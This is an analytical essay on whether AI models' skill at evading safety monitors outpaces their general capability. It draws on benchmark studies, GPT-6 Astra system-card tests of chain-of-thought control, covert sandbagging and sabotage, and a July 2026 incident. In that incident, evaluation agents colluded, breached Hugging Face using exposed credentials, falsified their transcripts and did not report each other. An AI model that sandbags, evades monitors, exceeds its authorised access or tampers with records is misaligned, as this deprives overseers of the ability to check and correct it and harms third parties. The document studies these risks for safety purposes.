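That pattern is typical of language models, and it is the main evidence against a large effective gap. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. A single component, which works like a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated positively with every other. Models that were better than others at academic questions were usually better at office work and programming too.

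If evasion follows the same pattern as these benchmarks, general capability should predict most of a model's skill at it. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found such a relationship between models' abilities in the building blocks of steganography and their scores on ordinary benchmarks. On this view, a model that was far better at hiding than its general score implied would be very unusual.

Even with a strong general factor, some models could be dangerously better at evasion than it predicts. Suppose the factor explains 79.4% of the variance in evasion skill, leaving 20.6% unexplained, and models' evasion ratings have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of 200 × √0.206 ≈ 91 points. In the first row of the table of invented gaps, the detector won 24% of the time. It would win 16% of the time against an evader one standard deviation better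 than predicted, and 10% against one two standard deviations better. If the deviations followed a bell curve, about one model in six would be at least one standard deviation above the prediction, so a developer who watches only one or two leading models can't assume they are close to it.

The general factor may also look stronger than it is because models improve over time in almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true reduction could be zero. Still, two skills can both improve over time for different reasons, and a change in training could then stop them from improving together.

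*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales according to what they demanded, then used the ratings to build ability profiles of 15 models. The scales correlated only moderately, but those correlations are between the demands of questions, so the profiles are better evidence of whether the same models are good at everything. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while its reasoning and its understanding of other minds improved when developers trained it to reason at length. Predicting what a monitor will notice probably draws more on understanding other minds than on knowing facts. A developer who put most of its effort into reasoning could therefore improve evasion faster than a benchmark full of factual questions would suggest. Such training might improve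 detection just as much, so this argument supports claim (b), that evasion outpaces the general index, better than it supports claim (c).

### What a leftover deviation would mean

Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long texts, following instructions and various kinds of paid work. None of them measures evasion, so the 79.4% figure can't show that evasion follows the same pattern.

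Evasion tests are also awkward to put on a leaderboard. A model's score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so when a better monitor replaces the old one, new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Many models refuse the task. Companies that run leaderboards also have little reason to add a sabotage test, because buyers use leaderboards to find models that do useful work.

With evasion scores for enough models, researchers could predict each model's score from its general capability and compare it with the actual score. A model that scored higher than predicted would be evading better than a typical model of its general capability. This would not necessarily mean that the skill had arrived early, because the test might have suited that model or the other models might have refused more often. Even a length limit can make a score differ from its prediction, as in the covert coordination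 results, where a generally stronger model did worse than a weaker one from the same company.

A leftover would be more convincing if it persisted against several monitors and appeared in different kinds of evasion. If the same models were unexpectedly good at hiding messages, coordinating covertly and concealing backdoors, those abilities would probably depend on a shared skill that general benchmarks miss. If each model was unexpectedly good at only one, developers would need a separate safety margin for each kind of evasion. Leftovers that grew with release date would support claim (b), but they would support claim (c) only if they grew faster than the equivalent leftovers for detection.

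Evasion wouldn't have to form a separate factor to matter. Zhu found that the benchmarks for paid work formed no factor of their own, yet three factors predicted a withheld paid-work benchmark slightly better than a single average did (81% of the variance explained, compared with 77%). The advantage disappeared with some methods of prediction. But this check works only when the other benchmarks include something similar to the withheld one. For a skill they don't represent, Zhu says researchers need an external criterion. For evasion, the obvious choice is how often a model gets past the monitors that developers use in practice.

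## What developers' pre-release tests show

Developers of the leading models can test how often a model gets past the monitors in actual use, because they own both the model and the monitors. Some now run such tests before a release and publish the results. The tests measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, and controllability, which is how far a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Developers want controllability to be low, because a model that can control what its reasoning says could leave out whatever a monitor would flag.

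In tests under ordinary conditions, the developer measures how much a monitor can learn while the model works without being asked to hide anything. In adversarial tests, the developer tells the model to evade the monitor. A model that is easy to monitor under ordinary conditions can still be good at evading the monitor when told to.

### Reasoning that a person could follow

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models under ordinary conditions. They scored the models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it without help, and on coverage, which is whether it contains every step the person would have needed to reach the same answer. A complete proof written in cipher would score 0 for legibility but could still score 4 for coverage. Skipping the hard step would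 lower the coverage score even if the rest of the reasoning were clearly written.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the scoring. To check it, the researchers damaged good reasoning on purpose. Rewriting the text in an encoding or an invented language cut legibility to half the maximum or less, and deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage. They then scored five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. They counted only correct answers, on the grounds that a model that solves a hard problem must have done the reasoning somewhere. These are the average scores as percentages of the maximum:

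| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. Chains that lost points were usually repetitive or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1's sometimes switched to Chinese. The scorer found no private codes.

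These scores are good evidence that the models of 2025 reasoned openly by default, but they don't show whether the models used steganography. A text whose working was complete and readable would get full marks on both measures even if its wording hid a message. Emmons and colleagues say that developers also need adversarial tests. The questions also date quickly, because later models may be able to silently solve problems that forced 2025 models to write out their working.

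### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI's approach, which the company announced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), is to ask a monitor a specific question about what a model did and check the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test:

- Intervention: the tester changes something, for example by adding a hint to the question, and the monitor has to say whether the change affected the model's answer.
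- Process: the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome property: the tester can check some fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. It is the square of their geometric mean, which is just their product:

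g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work. The 2025 backdoor game had no such safeguard against flagging everything.

OpenAI also varies whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and final answers, or everything. When OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, the monitor sees everything.

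### What Astra reveals when nobody asks it to hide

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. For most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, as did monitors that read everything. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every test. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, most of the gaps largely closed. Gaps remained in two tests, one of whether the model damages a user's existing work and one of whether a patient's own opinion sways its medical answer. In these cases, Astra gave reasons that looked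 independent of what had influenced it.

Astra also used some euphemism. On programming tasks that no one could complete honestly, it tended to describe its workaround as normal reorganisation of the code, while Sol more often described its own as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, and such wording is far from a secret code. Under ordinary conditions, then, the loss came mainly from reasoning that was not put into words. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that the model's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, but that people could generally understand it.

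The better score for action-only monitors is partly misleading. In one test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra disguised them more clumsily. OpenAI says Astra was no less intent on hiding them. The newer and stronger model was worse than its predecessor at hiding a short message, which is some evidence against the idea that every evasion skill is rising quickly. But this was only one task, and Astra might have done better with a different prompt.

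The monitor in these comparisons was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so it was judging the reasoning of a copy in Sol's case and of a newer, stronger model in Astra's. Related models sometimes read each other's text unusually well, so part of the gap may come from Sol's familiarity with its own style. The comparison is still quite realistic for trusted monitoring, because a developer who uses the last model to watch the next one will face the same disadvantage.

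### Control over the chain of thought

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on ordinary benchmark questions with an added instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. No leading model complied in more than 15.4% of its chains of thought, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

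Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, the controllability score fell more than tenfold during training. This suggested that developers could keep training models in the usual way without making the models' reasoning easier to manipulate. However, The Decoder noted that the study had not tested whether fine-tuning or targeted reinforcement learning could raise controllability.

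Six months later, OpenAI reported these scores for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The comparison uses a fixed length because long chains of thought are harder to control. Astra also produces shorter ones than Sol at the same effort setting, so its advantage in normal use is probably larger than the table suggests. AISI's test found that Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. The two tests give very different figures for Sol, but both show a large rise from Sol to Astra.

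In one example, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra described a desk in the sunlight and then gave the right answer, while the two Sol models thought about the question anyway. Astra could presumably recall the answer without any reasoning, so there was none for the description to hide. In another example, Astra worked through a physics problem in alternating capital and small letters, as instructed, and anyone could follow the working. The examples show that Astra can control the text it writes, but not that it can hide reasoning in it.

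In Astra, unlike earlier models, control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes (such as the recurrent depth reported in the press) were not specifically responsible for the increase. It found that control rose together with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

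In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three broader reasons why OpenAI can't rely on reading the chain of thought as much as before. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They are also getting smarter when they don't write out any reasoning. The first reason is a training pressure, similar to the spillover from penalties on final answers, and developers might be able to reduce it. The other two look more like consequences of general progress and would be harder to reverse. The published results don't show how much each contributes.

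### What happened when OpenAI told Astra to evade

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection, and removed those instructions from what the monitors saw. The outcomes depended heavily on whether the monitor could see Astra's actions:

| Instruction | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems during a coding task | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol | A specialised monitor caught nearly everything |
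| Break out of a restricted environment | Astra could evade it, especially at low reasoning effort | Caught every case |
| Attack a planted target | Caught fewer attacks once Astra knew about it | Caught every successful attack |
| Answer dangerous-knowledge questions badly | Caught less than 11% for Astra and nearly 100% for Sol | The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none, for either model |
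| Do programming tasks badly | Caught none of Astra's cases | The first layer of the production monitor caught 2.1% of Astra's cases |

In the sabotage test, the model had to carry out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights, while completing a genuine coding task. Astra's advantage over Sol was largest when OpenAI supplied step-by-step guidance and the model reasoned briefly. In one case, the specialised monitor accepted Astra's claim that the sabotage was a permitted test, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had persuaded its monitor in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI also tested its production system, which pages the security team about the most urgent cases, and Astra sometimes got its case assigned a lower priority.

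The restricted-environment test covered 40 coding tasks. Astra was more likely to mention its secret task when it reasoned for longer.

The planted-target test provides some evidence of inclination as well as ability. OpenAI had to tell Astra to attack, because it rarely did so unprompted. The reasoning-only monitor then caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught considerably fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had no written reasoning. GPT-6 Sol showed neither the tendency nor the ability to evade in this test. Astra's behaviour is better evidence of inclination than most prompted results, though a model told to attack may reasonably infer that it should also be discreet.

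The most serious result concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers decide how to restrict a model partly by testing whether it can help with dangerous work, so a model that hid its ability could escape restrictions it should have. When told to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's cases. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's. Sol did not sandbag on the programming tasks even when told to, so the two models can't be compared on those tasks.

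On the multiple-choice questions, the production monitor missed nearly all the sandbagging by both models, whether or not they were trying to hide it, so Astra's new control over its reasoning can't explain the failure. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, and the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring wasn't good at finding the difference in the reasoning. OpenAI concludes that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

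This is strong evidence for claim (a), early arrival in the strict sense, because Astra could already underperform undetected when told to, while still well short of being generally superhuman. For outright sabotage, the evidence is against early arrival as long as the monitor can see the actions, because destructive actions are easy to recognize.

### What the missing steganography is worth

OpenAI tested for hidden reasoning by giving models a secret mathematics problem to solve during a software task. The model had to put the answer in its code without a monitor detecting it. All the problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it could hardly solve them without writing out its reasoning. Neither Astra nor Sol could solve them undetected. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it usually solved when they were its only task, and GPT-6 Sol had the same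 trouble. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that read everything always detected it.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning and that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The system card puts the limit at tasks a model can complete without a chain of thought.

The finding fits well with the independent tests. The models Karpov tested could hardly ever reason in hidden text, and most of the models that Schulz and colleagues tested couldn't either. Astra also did well when OpenAI told it to evade in other ways, so it is less likely to have ignored the instruction here.

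A negative result should reassure a developer more if the test was likely to reveal the skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can reason steganographically (the numbers are invented). A negative result lowers that estimate to about 2% if the test would expose the skill 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if it would expose the skill 30% of the time.

Several features of OpenAI's test suggest that it belongs nearer the low end. It relied on prompting, and further training might bring out more ability. The monitor was also looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which a monitor in normal use would not be. And the cover task may have been hard. With the more favourable cover that Schulz and colleagues used, the older and weaker GPT-5.5 had already shown a simple form of the steganographic reasoning that OpenAI failed to find in Astra.

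A model that can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being detected could do so on a test of steganography. OpenAI tested a version of this problem by telling Astra to be less monitorable during a monitorability test, and the monitor caught less of its cheating. Telling Astra to be more monitorable didn't help. There is no evidence that Astra sandbagged the mathematics test, and a model that wanted to seem harmless would probably have hidden its skill at sandbagging too. But developers can't rule out sandbagging in later models by repeating the same test.

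Even if Astra has no steganographic skill, OpenAI's inference about the size of the risk goes too far, because a harmful task may require reasoning that isn't incriminating. An agent that intended to weaken a security check could write pages about how the check works, which an honest programmer would also need to understand, and leave out only its decision to weaken it. OpenAI's mathematics test could not detect this possibility, because any mathematics was out of place in the software task and so gave the model away. A lack of steganographic skill would limit Astra only on harmful tasks that need long reasoning that looks harmful, rather than on all tasks that need long reasoning.

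Models are also becoming able to do more tasks without written reasoning. AISI measured each model's time horizon on mathematics competition problems solved in a single forward pass, and found 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure, but the figure is within the LessWrong team's estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. A horizon of half an hour would considerably widen any risk that is limited to tasks a model can do without written reasoning.

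The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, who works on monitorability at OpenAI, as saying that he is deeply worried by the trend and that there is currently no good substitute for reading the chain of thought. His colleague Micah Carroll called the decline important, especially in adversarial tests, and said companies should agree on shared limits to avoid a race to the bottom. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well behaved, but the card doesn't say what the limit is.

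### Fewer warnings and fewer offences

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it did better than Sol on tests of whether a model behaves as intended. In one test, the company replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with each model. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In a version of the planted-target test that didn't order the models to attack, Sol tried to exploit the target in 59.6% of cases at maximum effort and Astra never did.

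The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of it the monitor catches:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share caught

The number of flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as large a share. Most of the serious misbehaviour involves visible actions, such as using a credential without permission, so weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the card that reports fewer flags also reports that monitors with full access did worse on Astra in most conditions, so the drop may partly reflect missed misbehaviour. The planted-target result is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could check the attacks directly.

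Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. It mentioned that possibility in its reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that suspicion doesn't explain the whole difference, but a model that writes down less of its reasoning may also write down fewer of its suspicions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned possibly being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

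### How Anthropic's results compare

In Anthropic's clearest experiment on hidden reasoning, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never learned to hide plans for backdoors in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also got a negative result. Anthropic used training, which is a stronger method than OpenAI's prompting, but its model was much weaker than Astra.

Claude models seem to have been well ahead of OpenAI's on controllability until Astra caught up. Larger Claude models have usually had more control than smaller ones, as expected from their greater general capability. But Claude Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1 under one standard prompt, so the skill doesn't rise with every release. One possible reason for Claude's early lead is that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought, which Redwood Research criticised. If so, a developer's training mistakes could affect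 controllability as much as its models' general capability does.

### From one release to the next

Claim (b) is that evasion skill rises faster than general capability. OpenAI's controllability scores show the skill growing very quickly but not accelerating, when measured by the odds that the model follows the instruction. Those odds rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and eightfold from Sol to Astra. In percentage points, the gains were 14 and then 45, which looks like a sharp acceleration because percentage points understate gains near the bottom of the scale.

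The size of the gain also depends on the length of the reasoning. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores for chains of thought of around 5,000 tokens, using a slightly different set of tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction 0.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 0.4% and Sol 1.3%. The odds rose only threefold from GPT-5.5 to Sol. A reader of that card alone would have seen scores near zero that moved up and down a little, and might easily have missed the rise in shorter reasoning.

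OpenAI found that Sol's reasoning was about as monitorable as GPT-5.5's on average, with gains in some tests and losses in others. Yet Sol was a much better model overall. OpenAI called it "a step function better", and thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called it a substantial improvement. From Sol to Astra, general capability again rose a lot, but monitorability fell substantially. A developer could not have predicted that fall from the size of the general improvement alone. The comparison is rough, though, because OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in the earlier card and GPT-5.6 Sol in the later one.

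The best evidence for claim (b) is the growth in unverbalised reasoning. The time horizon AISI measured rose 8.6-fold between Sol and Astra, whose system cards appeared about ten weeks apart. At METR's general rate of a doubling every 89 days, a time horizon would grow by about 70% in ten weeks. Even if contamination had doubled Astra's figure, the rise would still be more than fourfold. But progress comes in jumps as new models are released, so a single pair can differ from the long-run trend in either direction. The test also covered only mathematics, Astra's strongest area on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

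GPT-6 Sol is closer to GPT-5.6 Sol in general strength. OpenAI found no clear improvement in its cybersecurity skills and slightly lower scores on debugging research code, but its control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 23.2%. This is some evidence that control can grow without much general progress, though the increase is small next to Astra's. However, GPT-6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws in the code reviews by Yang and colleagues, so the two models are not equally capable at everything.

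None of these cards can settle claim (c), that evasion skill rises faster than detection skill, because each new card tends to come with a new monitor, new tests or both. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitors, which is further evidence that evasion is improving but doesn't show that it is improving faster than detection.

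## What agents did in the July 2026 incident

In most of the tests and experiments so far, researchers told models to hide something or trained them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents colluded without any such instruction while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep each agent cut off from the others and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

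The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was superhuman in general. According to OpenAI, the research model is similar in scale to Sol, and its training encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents.

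### How the collaboration formed

The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. One agent decided its task was impossible and left a request for help in a shared internal system. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

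This speed is less surprising given how the research model was trained. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board two days before the new one appeared. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool and was then strengthened by rewards. This is evidence for the argument by Motwani and colleagues that ordinary training could lead to collusion in agents with no prior wish to deceive, although these agents made little effort to hide their collusion from people.

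Before the agents could talk, they had to find the same board. This took much less tacit coordination than choosing a signal with no contact, because they had few other systems within reach and could see traces of each other's activity. Once they could talk, they had no need for Schelling points, but some of what followed resembles the tacit agreement in the laboratory coordination games. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too terse to make sense, perhaps because the reader was a copy of the writer and had a similar task. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

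### How they divided the work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had no such grader, and the answers alone would have earned full marks. Most of what the agents did over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this imagined grader.

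The agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

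The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could stop it. These rules sometimes restrained them. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

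Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. Others could not benefit the agent that ran them. An agent shut down once it submitted its work, so it gained nothing from learning how the grading worked, but several arranged for that information to reach the board after they shut down. Some agents tried to bring down the program they were supposed to attack, and would almost certainly fail their task if the experiment didn't work. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents whose budgets were nearly spent, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One agent volunteered for a dangerous test and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

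The volunteers often sacrificed less than it seems, because many had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and thought the grader would fail them anyway. The agents also shared an interest in beating the same grader. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents or building up the group. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely. They also noticed no agents that took from the group while leaving the shared work to others.

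None of the agents reported the others, which may matter more to a developer. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none tried. Some of the agents that took part were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI later used as the monitor in its tests of Astra. This weakens the assumption that a model is trustworthy because it is older or less capable. It doesn't show that Sol is a bad monitor, because a model may act differently when its task is to report misconduct.

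### The attack

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next morning, it had obtained internal data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on them. The agents were looking for records that would reveal how the grader worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

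METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. General benchmarks usually score a model working by itself, so the nominal gap may understate the group's advantage over a monitor. A monitor only slightly weaker than one agent may be much weaker than several hundred copies that share their discoveries. However, the investigators found it hard to tell how difficult the milestones were, and by July 13 the group still hadn't found a general way past the grader it imagined.

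### Readable messages and unread reasoning

The agents put their messages to each other in an unusual place and wrote them in clipped English, full of abbreviations and technical terms. An outsider would struggle to follow a single message without its context, but the agents did not try to hide the content or disguise it as something else.

The agents also exchanged files. METR identified 5,855, mostly in standard compression formats, which an engineer can easily reverse. Another 28 were in a common encrypted format, so they count as ciphered rather than steganographic. The agents made more use of cryptography to prove who they were. After some cases of mistaken identity on the last day, 19 agents began signing messages digitally, which shows who wrote a message but doesn't hide its contents. They sent 429 signed messages in all.

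METR reports no steganography, but it didn't look for any. It ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people, evading security checks and communicating elsewhere, but none for hidden meanings in ordinary text. The storage area that held the board also contained about 18.8 million other entries. The investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to check that these didn't look like deliberate communication, but a well-hidden message would pass that check by definition. The incident therefore provides good evidence that these agents could collude without steganography, but almost none about whether they also used it.

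The agents' chains of thought were readable too, and many revealed the plan. Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but concluded that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. OpenAI calls the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the graders.

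One of the twelve searches looked for agents that planned to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the grader, and it found none. This is odd, because the agents expected the grader to read their transcripts and worked hard to change what the transcripts would show about their actions. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, this policy preserved the most incriminating evidence. But the agents' openness shows only that they saw no need to disguise their reasoning, and Astra's later scores for control show that a model can become able to do so even when its developer tries to avoid training on its reasoning.

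OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This implies that the system was not monitoring these evaluations. The company's earlier monitoring had focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research runs.

The claim is plausible because the reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and an alert would not necessarily have stopped the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after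 a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The agents therefore went unnoticed for days without the skills that the hypothesis is about. Knowing the exact effective gap between these agents and a trusted model would not have helped a developer, because no trusted model was reading the agents' work. The incident does support a weaker form of claim (a), early arrival in the strict sense, because models that were well short of generally superhuman could already organise large-scale collusion that did real damage. It provides no evidence on claims (b) and (c), which concern how quickly evasion skill grows.

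### Falsified records

Some agents also learned to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were still visible. The agents also wanted to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that any succeeded. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering, and about half did under looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the grading.

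These tests did no damage, but they could undermine one of the more reassuring results about monitoring. When OpenAI later told Astra to sabotage its systems, a monitor that could see the model's actions caught nearly everything. That result depends on an accurate record of the actions. A trusted model given a false record could miss even a crude attack. Developers would have to protect the record, which is a matter of computer security rather than of how capable the monitor is compared with the model it watches.

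The two accounts differ on what the agents managed to falsify. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record that the agents couldn't reach, but neither report makes clear whether they do.

According to both accounts, the agents were trying to fool automated graders and seldom tried to deceive people. The clearest exceptions were misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. The rarity of attempts to deceive people is somewhat reassuring about long-term scheming against humans, but much less so about trusted monitoring, because a trusted model is also an automated reader. The agents also frequently reasoned about how to get around automated security checks, so they may have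 learned to treat any automated check as an obstacle.

### What the investigators could have missed

OpenAI limited the investigators to events from June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the public report and allowed it only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

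Even with these restrictions, the investigators published far more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI did. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

A bigger limitation is that people could read only a tiny part of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying but could not rule it out, and other copies of the same model had joined in the collusion.

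The first search for deception missed the falsified records, and the investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying anything. A search designed to find such cases still missed some, including one by the agent that had started the board. The falsification was crude and appeared in about one transcript in fourteen, so rarer or better hidden behaviour would be much easier to miss.

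A further problem is that OpenAI selected most of the final set of transcripts by searching for ExploitGym agents that had used the main message board. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board and traced 99 of them to agents in the set. The set therefore covered the board well, but the check could not detect agents, among the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, that coordinated without using the board. METR did find other channels, which seemed to carry only a small share of the communication, but it found them because agents used them openly.

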